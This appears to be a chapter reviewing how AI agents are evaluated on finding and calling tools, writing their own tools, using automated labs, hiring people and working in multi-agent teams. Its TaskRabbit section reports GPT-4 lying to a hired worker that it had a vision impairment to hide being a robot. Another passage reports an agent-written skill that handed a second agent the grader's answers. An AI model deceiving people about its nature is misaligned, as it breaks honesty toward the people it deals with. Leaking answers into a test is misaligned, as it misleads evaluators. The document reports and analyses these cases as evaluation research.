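*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured finding a tool separately from calling it. Models traded cryptocurrencies and American shares with simulated money at live prices for 30 days in April and May 2026. The agent had ten fixed tools in the basic setup, while in another it could search a catalogue of 305, with five essential tools always loaded.

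To score tool searches, the researchers rated every tool from 0 to 4 for relevance to trading, then averaged the ratings of the tools that each search returned, scaled so that the maximum is 1. To score tool calls, they calculated the share that had valid inputs, returned something usable and did not pointlessly repeat an earlier call.

| Model | Relevance of tools found | Valid calls | Return with 10 fixed tools | Return with 305 searchable tools |
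|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.920 | 99.8% | 3.45% | 5.73% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.805 | 66.6% | −2.07% | 7.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.785 | 82.5% | −0.12% | 7.09% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.736 | 97.8% | 6.83% | 2.55% |

Qwen3-Max was the worst at finding relevant tools but almost always called them correctly. Grok 4.20 found more relevant tools, but a third of its calls failed. A test with hand-picked tools would have shown that Qwen3-Max calls tools well without revealing that it has trouble finding them. The relevance score is a rough measure of retrieval because a tool can be relevant to trading in general without being the one the agent needs at that moment.

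With the larger catalogue, three models earned more and one earned less. These returns come from one month of trading with one account per setup, so luck may explain much of the difference. Grok 4.20 made the most money with the larger catalogue despite its many failed calls.

### What a score with hand-picked tools says about deployment

When a tester supplies the tools, the score measures how well the agent chooses among them and uses them, but not how well it finds them. The score can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the agent will perform in deployment, depending on whether the tester or the agent's own search is better at providing the right tools.

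Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks when it has the right tools, and its own search finds them for 60% of tasks. If the chance of success with the right tools stays the same, it will complete 48% in deployment. A tester who knows the solution to every task can always supply the right tools and will measure 80%, which is far too high. A tester who has to guess, and supplies the right tools for only half the tasks, will measure 40%, which is too low.

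MCP-Atlas and the main DynamicMCPBench test resemble the first case, since their designers started from known solutions. Tests for dangerous capabilities can be closer to the second, because nobody has a full list of the ways to do the task. A deployed agent can also rephrase a failed query or, as *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* proposes, try several candidate tools separately before committing to one, which a fixed set of tools rules out. A failure with hand-picked tools may therefore show only that the tester picked the wrong ones. A pass shows that the agent can use those tools, but not that it would have found them, or whether they let it solve new problems or only save it work.

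Kamiński and colleagues conclude that a pass rate means little unless the tester also reports which tools the agent could see and how it got them. The test date also matters. When they repeated recorded calls on live servers, only 33% of the calls that went through returned the same result as before. Almost all the rest still worked but gave different answers.

To predict how well an agent will do for a particular group of users, a tester should run it with those users' tool catalogue and search program. To find out how well the agent could do, the tester should also supply the best tools available, because someone may later improve the search without changing the model. In the DynamicMCPBench comparison, having the search return 32 tools instead of four was enough to raise MiniMax-M3's score from 18.0% to 36.7%.

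## Writing new tools, calling services and hiring people

An agent won't find what it needs in a catalogue if nobody has built the right tool, or if the job requires a laboratory or physical work. It can instead write a program, send the problem to a service that has the expertise, or pay someone. It still has to specify what it needs, check the result, and use tokens or spend money to get it.

### Writing a program and keeping it

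Suppose the loan agent writes its own equation solver. The agent can test the program on a loan whose rate it already knows. A £10,000 loan repaid over 48 months at 1% a month has a monthly payment of £263.34, so the program should return 1% when the agent enters that payment. If it does, the agent can save the program with a short description and run it the next time someone asks about a loan.

Saving a program takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if the agent uses the program often enough. If writing, testing and filing the solver takes 6,000 tokens and each later use saves 1,500, the agent breaks even on the fourth use. But a program that runs only once can still be worth writing if the agent had no other way to get the answer.

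In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), a strong model wrote Python functions for a type of task, and a cheaper model used them on similar tasks. The pair did about as well as more expensive models at a lower cost. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that played Minecraft by writing programs and storing the successful ones in a library. Without the library, its progress levelled off in the later stages. Minecraft suits this approach because its tasks build on one another. For example, a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine the iron for an iron pickaxe.

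Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, tested an agent that made its own tools while fixing real software bugs. It started with only a command line, which already let it run any code. They gave it instructions for making tools and, after each step, a reminder to consider whether a new one would help. One tool the agent made edited files and printed a warning when the text to be replaced wasn't there. The standard command reports success in that case, so an agent can treat a bug as fixed when it has changed nothing.

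On a sample of 50 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with neither addition, 64% with the instructions alone and 76% with both. The agent made about three tools per bug with or without the reminder, so the extra success may have come from better tools or from stopping to think. Xia and colleagues could have separated these explanations by testing a reminder to reflect without tool-making, but they did not. The sample is also small, so the 12-point gain is only six bugs. On the full set of 500, the complete system raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 70.6% to 75.4% and those of three other models by just over three points each. The weakest model they tried, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% on the sample because it didn't understand why it should make tools and often got stuck in a loop.

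### Code helps more than a saved library

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Microsoft, is the best controlled comparison so far. It tested two models on the same tasks with five different sets of tools. The tasks included 174 at a simulated software company and 480 in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In one condition the agent had a command line and a folder that persisted from task to task, and its prompt encouraged it to save reusable tools there. The table gives average scores in percent.

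| What the agent could use | Software company, Opus 4.8 | Software company, GPT-5.5 | Professional work, Opus 4.8 | Professional work, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs that can only call the fixed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Command line and fixed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Command line | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Command line and saved tools | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

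Replacing the fixed tools with a command line raised scores by 22 to 25 points at the software company and by 5 to 7 points on the professional work. Letting the agent write programs that could call only the fixed tools mostly made little difference. Most of the command line's benefit therefore seems to have come from letting the agent do things the fixed tools didn't allow. However, the researchers built the software company's 60 fixed tools themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

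The saved library made no detectable difference to the scores, even though the agents used it. They created 75 tools across the four runs and reused 42 of them in later tasks. Calls to saved tools succeeded about as often as freshly written code with Opus 4.8, but less often with GPT-5.5. Saving tools probably helped little because these models could quickly rewrite most of what they needed.

Two earlier systems had a more basic problem, because they rarely reused what they saved in their libraries. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined LEGO-Prover, which writes formal mathematical proofs and saves small results, called lemmas, for later use. In 189 successful attempts with GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover never used the same saved lemma word for word in two different proofs. With o3-mini, it solved 27.8% of a sample of problems, while a simpler system given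 the same number of attempts solved 19.4%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 14 times as much, and on an equal budget it solved only 15.3%. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) had already found very little reuse in LEGO-Prover and a second system. It attributed most of the improvement to the systems correcting their own mistakes and comparing several answers to the same problem.

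Agents also tend to rewrite code that another agent has written for them. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski (2026) had agents write code libraries and gave these to other agents to use on 242 programming problems. The second group used the libraries but also rewrote functions already in them, mainly because the libraries were rigid or awkward to use.

Saved material can make an agent perform worse. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. In one condition, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it, then a fresh agent attempted the task with those skills. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

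| Agent | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills human experts curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Li and colleagues read some of the runs to find out why. In one, writing the skill used up the time for the task. In another, the skill stated that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres, and the second agent used the conversion without checking it. The benchmark's grader now also accepts the millimetre reading, so this example shows an unchecked assumption more than a wrong answer. The Codex and Gemini agents usually didn't open the skills. An unopened skill should leave the score unchanged, so this can't explain why they did worse than with no skills, and part of the drop remains unexplained.

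The clearest success for a skill written by an agent was misleading, because that agent had worked in the same environment where a second agent would be graded using the skill. The skill named the exact faulty components and what the grader would look for, so it gave the second agent the answers and was useless for any other task. An evaluator who lets an agent bring saved tools into a test therefore has to check what is in them.

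Testing a tool before saving it seems to help. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that skill libraries with such a check usually beat those that accept whatever the agent proposes. One system it covers accepts a change to a skill only if the change improves results on separate test problems. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex did better with skills it had written itself than with none. That comparison included only the 47 tasks that Codex's skills covered, so it may leave out tasks where Codex couldn't write a useful skill.

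By late 2026, agents were writing programs routinely. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program or script in 89 computer-use tasks (84.8%). To find a person's 2024 medical records among the files on a desktop, for example, it wrote a program that combined all the images into one so it could read them together. It created 776 files over the whole test and ran only about a quarter of them more than once, so most were disposable. Evaluators can therefore capture most of what tool-making adds just by giving the agent a working command line. Without one, the agent's score may be far too low.

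### An automated laboratory

An agent can't mix chemicals just by writing a program. It needs a service to do that, and its main job becomes writing requests the provider can carry out and interpreting the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced one such project in February 2026, with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a liquid extracted from cells instead of in living cells. The mixture has many ingredients, and a small change to one can affect how well the others work. GPT-5's goal was to find the recipe that made a standard fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe each round roughly like this:

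1. GPT-5 designs plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tests 78 recipes four times and includes control samples.
2. A program checks each design against the laboratory's rules on ingredients, volumes, layout and controls, so that only designs the equipment can run go ahead.
3. Ginkgo's software turns the design into instructions for robots, which mix the ingredients, incubate them and measure how much protein they produce.
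4. GPT-5 receives the measurements, writes up what it thinks they mean and designs the next plates.

In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published one. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 chose the recipes and interpreted the results, while Ginkgo's staff loaded the machines and adjusted the materials. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical samples differed by more than 40%. Staff changed several of the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested new ingredients. Staff ordered the ones they could buy, but most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale.

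After the third round, staff switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and the paper with the best published recipe. Cost and yield both improved greatly in the next round. Because these changes were made together, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5.

The cost per gram covers only the ingredients, not the robots, the staff or GPT-5 itself. The $698 recipe is also a limited benchmark for GPT-5's contribution, because it doesn't show what a conventional optimisation program would have found with the same 480 plates. Still, Smith and colleagues show that a model with no physical abilities can run a long series of experiments if a laboratory accepts its designs. Asking GPT-5 only to write a recipe would have tested little more than its performance in the first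 round, when it had no results to learn from.

The automatic check on each design can catch a plate with no control samples, but not a poor hypothesis about which ingredient matters. It also doesn't guarantee that the laboratory will run the experiment exactly as designed. When the laboratory was busy, some samples incubated for longer or shorter than the planned 20 hours. From the fourth round on, GPT-5 received the actual times along with the results. Without this kind of information, an agent can wrongly attribute the effects of a fault in the service to whatever it is testing.

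### A layer that supplies the missing skill

A service can also do work that the model can describe but can't reliably carry out. *Incalmo* (2025) gives an example from cybersecurity, where companies test their defences by having someone attack their networks. The model decides what to do in general terms, and specialised software turns each decision into operations on the network.

The researchers built 40 test networks, each with several computers. Without the layer, leading models mostly failed to complete the tests, even with the best existing techniques. With it, even a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded on most of the networks, so the layer mattered more than the size of the model. Successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

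A test of Haiku 3.5 by itself would have missed this. The models were evidently good enough at deciding what to do but lacked a reliable way to do it. Once someone has built such a layer, other people can connect it to other models, so it can change the results for many systems. The layer only supports the operations its designers included, and on a task that needed others, the models would again lack a reliable way to act. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

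### The TaskRabbit worker

Some jobs need a person, and the best-known case of an AI system hiring one comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The system hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. The worker then provided the answer, according to the brief account in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Vice reported that GPT-4 had tricked a real person "in order to get what it wanted done".

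ARC Evals, which ran the test and is now called METR, later published most of the transcript as *The TaskRabbit example*. It shows that the researchers did much of the work. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250 on it and the false name Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described what was on the screen.

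GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker and explained the task. The worker created the account within minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate the problem to another copy of itself, which would have had the same trouble. A researcher deleted this reasoning and wrote in its place that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then took a screenshot of the puzzle and sent it to the worker, who solved it.

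The worker asked about robots after the website responded with a second CAPTCHA. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The researchers had given it a false name, but it made up the lie about its eyesight itself. The worker sent the second answer about five minutes later. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip, then went back to the login page and found that the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test there to avoid bothering the worker further.

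The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deal with a hired worker and would deceive one without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could have thought of hiring someone, found a way to pay or recovered from a setback without help. ARC Evals allowed the help because it wanted to explore what might be just out of reach for models at the time. In its later tests, researchers stepped in only when a model refused to continue. The system card reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at the broader task of replicating itself autonomously.

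Even with this help, GPT-4 never got into the account. The worker did everything GPT-4 asked, but a person takes minutes to reply and a CAPTCHA expires sooner than that. GPT-4 also reviewed and tipped the worker before checking that the second answer worked.

### Hiring sites for agents

RentAHuman, which launched in early February 2026, lets agents search for, book and pay people through an MCP server or another programming interface, so an agent no longer needs a researcher to operate the browser. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes early examples, including $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place and a request to collect a package from a post office. The article calls the site "probably just a gimmick".

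Far more people have signed up to RentAHuman than there are jobs on it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups in July, and the platform advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on 20 February. About a third had been posted through the programming interfaces, which people can use as well as AI agents. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed that nobody had filled the job. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), written the same month, describes how a reporter earned nothing on the platform.

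*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other listings that weren't really jobs left 779, of which 404 had already been cancelled. Only 72 of the 779 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 account names. The labels are unreliable because users or the platforms supply them. Of two rival sites, one had no open listings in August and the other had four.

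RentAHuman's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator mentions live projects, including a laundromat that an AI system manages. But neither the profile nor the listing counts show how often a person finishes a job for an agent, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate how often hiring succeeds. Agents can also use ordinary job sites, as GPT-4 did, so a count of listings on RentAHuman doesn't show how often agents hire people overall.

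An agent that hires someone for a physical job has to rely on evidence from the worker. It can test a program or repeat a measurement, but it can't go and see whether someone collected a package. Of the 779 listings, 37% included a request for a photo, 27% for a video and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. A photo may be enough to show that someone collected a package, but not that they held up a sign for a whole hour. Asking for more evidence makes the job more intrusive, and the worker may refuse it.

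## Delegating to other agents

Another AI agent can start work immediately, and thousands can work at once, whereas a hired person takes minutes or days to reply. The agent that hands out the work is usually called the lead agent or orchestrator, and the others are its workers or subagents. The workers often run on the same model as the lead agent. Such a team can't count on its members having different skills, as a team of different systems can, so any advantage has to come from extra computation or from how the agents divide the job.

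### From one request to many workers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the team of agents behind the research feature in Claude. In one test, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. A team succeeded by sharing out the searches. A job like this runs roughly as follows:

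1. The lead agent makes a plan and splits the task. Here it might give each worker eight companies. It also saves the plan to a file, because the scaffold cuts off its context after 200,000 tokens.
2. It writes a brief for each worker, with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. A brief might ask for the current directors of eight named companies, taken from official filings, in a table.
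3. The workers search in parallel, each with its own context window. If one step needs the result of another, the lead agent runs them in sequence. For example, someone has to get the list of companies before anyone can look up their boards.
4. The lead agent reads what comes back and checks for gaps. If it finds any, it can send out more workers.
5. It merges the results into one answer, and a separate agent matches each claim to a source.

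*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) describes a similar coordinator for software projects. The coordinator also passes finished work from one specialist to the next when their tasks depend on each other.

Anthropic had the most to learn about how a lead agent should split up a task and brief its workers. Early lead agents sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. Others wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". After one such brief, a worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the prompt, such as using one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research. In the 2025 version, the lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of workers to finish, so it couldn't redirect one that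 had misunderstood its brief.

### What a team adds

Much of the benefit of delegating comes from using more computation. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. A single agent can also use more tokens, but it eventually fills its context window. Each worker starts with an empty context window, reads as much as it needs and returns a short summary, so the lead agent doesn't have to fit every page the workers read into its own.

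Working in parallel also saves time. Anthropic cut research time on complex questions by up to 90% by running three to five workers at once and letting each make several tool calls in parallel. This can let an agent meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, though it doesn't reduce the total work.

A second agent can also check the first one's work by doing the same task separately, which could catch the loan agent's wrong equations. Suppose two agents each write the right equation 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, only one is right, so comparing the equations reveals the error. But if both agents run on the same model and misread the same questions, they will agree on the wrong equation and the comparison won't reveal it.

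A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared mistakes use up the benefit of a larger team. If the errors of any two of N agents have a correlation of ρ, the team provides about as much evidence as this many independent agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents is 0.5, ten agents provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how much independent evidence a team provides and whether more agents would add any.

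### What gets lost between agents

A worker's summary leaves things out. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent could read, and M the messages that agents compute from C. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than their source does:

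I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models are not ideal readers, so a team may still do better than a single agent. Tran and Kiela replaced random parts of the text with random tokens and compared a single agent with a chain of agents that pass notes forward. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the chain did clearly better at 70%. Splitting the work seems to help when the relevant material is hard to pick out.

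Agents may also fail to pass on what only they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a choice among four candidates. All five saw the same four clues, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further clues, which favoured the right one. A single copy that saw all the clues chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five copies, which had the same clues between them, chose correctly only 18.2% of the time after a debate, below the 25% expected from guessing. Every agent mentioned both of the further clues it had seen in only 6% of cases. Larger models may share information better, but a tester who checked only that the team had all the information it needed would miss this failure.

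Discussion can also spread a mistake. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two probabilities. In each round, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, the expected change in that share is:

(1 − p)a − pb

The change is negative whenever p is greater than a / (a + b). Suppose a is 20% and b is 10%, so the threshold is two thirds. A group that starts at 50% right improves to 55%, while one that starts at 80% right drops to 76%. Discussion can therefore make a strong group less accurate even when agents are twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, because the group has more right answers to lose. The model assumes that neither probability depends on how many of the others are right, which is unrealistic for agents that tend to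 follow a majority.

In the same study, five copies of Llama debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds. All five agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered separately. A lead agent that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the debaters most on some of the questions they got wrong.

Coordination takes work too. If every agent can write to every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four agents have six pairs and 32 have 496. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use rose with the square of the number of agents, while accuracy first rose and then fell. Wu and colleagues tried teams of one to 32 agents on eight web applications. Total token use kept rising with team size, but use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Eight is not necessarily the best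 size, because token use per agent doesn't measure whether the software works.

### 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to measure when these gains outweigh the costs. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a team design and a benchmark. A later revision has 260. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted four of the benchmarks, and eight of them attempted the other two. The prompts and tools stayed the same, and the researchers aimed to give teams and single agents equal computation. They compared five designs, or architectures:

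- A single agent does everything in one loop.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three workers and checks what they return.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate until they reach a consensus or run out of rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the workers can also message each other.

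The table gives the average score of a single agent and the relative change with the best and worst team designs. For example, +80.8% on the finance benchmark means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
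| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%), but individual effects were large in both directions. The finance questions are easy to divide. One worker can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations, while the orchestrator combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check an inventory that all of them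 could already see, and one to do the crafting. Only the crafting agent was necessary, and the messages between agents used up computation that the task needed.

In the study's most quoted figures, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. They estimated these figures from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent teams could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, which already failed on more than half the tasks. The effect on final answers was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%, almost the same as single agents.

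Central checking still looks useful, because agents in centralised teams left out necessary context much less often than single agents or independent teams did. But the independent teams were an especially weak comparison, because nothing in their design could catch a mistake. Even a simple majority vote might have narrowed the gap. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for their other measures of coordination.

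### A weak fit and an uncertain threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 results to predict how well a system would do. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of messages, overhead and errors added very little. R² rises to 0.413 if the equation uses each model's average single-agent score on these benchmarks, but a tester has to run the benchmarks to get that score.

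The equation was better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It correctly identified the best of the five designs for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing. But for three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly ranked the hybrid team first every time.

The study's main practical rule is that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent scores above roughly 45%. The rule has some support beyond the original four benchmarks, as it predicted correctly for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Among the three newer models, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%.

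The exact threshold is much less certain. It comes from a part of the equation in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here P is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a score of about 45%. But the 0.040 has a margin of error from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below that. The 0.236 is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the researchers allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark.

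Kim and colleagues nonetheless call this saturation effect their most robust finding. But the coefficient that survived the correction is for the single-agent score, and it mainly shows that tasks that are easy for a single agent are also easy for teams. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per configuration, with margins of error of about 20 points, so a single agent with an unusually high score would tend to look better than its team even if the two were equally good. Workbench is an exception, since single agents scored 62.9% and decentralised teams still did slightly better. A tester could reasonably expect smaller gains when the single agent is already strong, but a single-agent score of 50% is not a good enough reason to skip the team test.

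### Equal budgets and larger ones

Anthropic's results seem much more favourable. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. But Anthropic also reports that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, while teams use about 15 times as many. The team therefore probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from the extra tokens.

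Developers can compare a single agent with a team at equal budgets to learn how best to organise a fixed amount of computation. If the team has a larger budget, the comparison can show whether it achieves something the single agent did not. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often care more about this second result, because a user with enough money can also pay for a larger team. To attribute the result to teamwork, though, they would also have to give the single agent a larger budget.

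Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule for comparisons in which the amounts of computation are not quite equal. A comparison can show that communication helps only if the agents that don't communicate have at least as much computation as the team. If those agents perform as well as the team with the same amount or less, the comparison shows that communication doesn't help.

The rule helps in interpreting the results of Kim and colleagues, whose budgets may not have been as equal as they intended. Their settings allow a single agent ten iterations but a centralised team up to 45, because each of its three workers can have three in each of five rounds. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but got only a third as many successes per thousand tokens. If the teams had more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against them, but some of their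 gain on the finance questions may have come from the extra computation.

Repeated attempts by one model are often harder for a team of agents to beat than a single attempt. Choi and colleagues tested debate on 14 combinations of model and benchmark in 2025, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed the results. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote among the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also looked at eight studies that compared teams with repeated sampling or with a single agent on a matched budget, and teams did no better in 74% of the comparisons. He did not choose the studies at random, and most came from researchers who were sceptical of teams, so the percentage may not hold for the field as a whole.

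Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, giving each the same limit on thinking tokens. At 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the averages were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did better only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either to reason usefully.

A team of agents can solve problems that a single agent misses, even when the team's average score is lower. Tran and Kiela analysed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 1,175 questions and found that a single agent got 33% right and a chain of agents 29%. But the chain got 72 questions right that the single agent had got wrong, so together they answered 39% correctly. The single agent might also have solved some of those 72 on a second attempt. Still, an evaluator who wants to know what a system can do should test both setups.

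Newer designs give a better picture of what teams of agents can do. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) increased a team from one agent to 16, all running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The team's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 38.1% to 65.3% as total computation grew, though on SWE-bench Verified the gains stopped after eight agents. The team's design also mattered. At about 20 million tokens per question, eight Qwen agents in the new design scored 60.0%, while 16 in an older one scored 26.0%. With a stronger Claude model, eight coordinated agents scored 79.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, while four agents in a standard parallel setup scored 72.0% using a similar number of tokens per question. An evaluator who tries only one poor design may therefore greatly underestimate what a team could do.

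A team's advantage can also be small when the single agent is very good. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the best single-agent setup scored 83.7% on BrowseComp and a team scored 86.6%.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

These experiments mostly used teams of fewer than 20 agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of up to 100 on 24-hour tasks and found that scores kept rising, but by less and less. In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger team to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

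The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they did it:

1. On 1 September, staff launched groups of agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a set of major problems with a million-dollar prize for each, and on several others. The agents ran on an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.
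2. Staff gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
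5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on messaging each other. Parallel work matters at this scale because a single agent producing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens.

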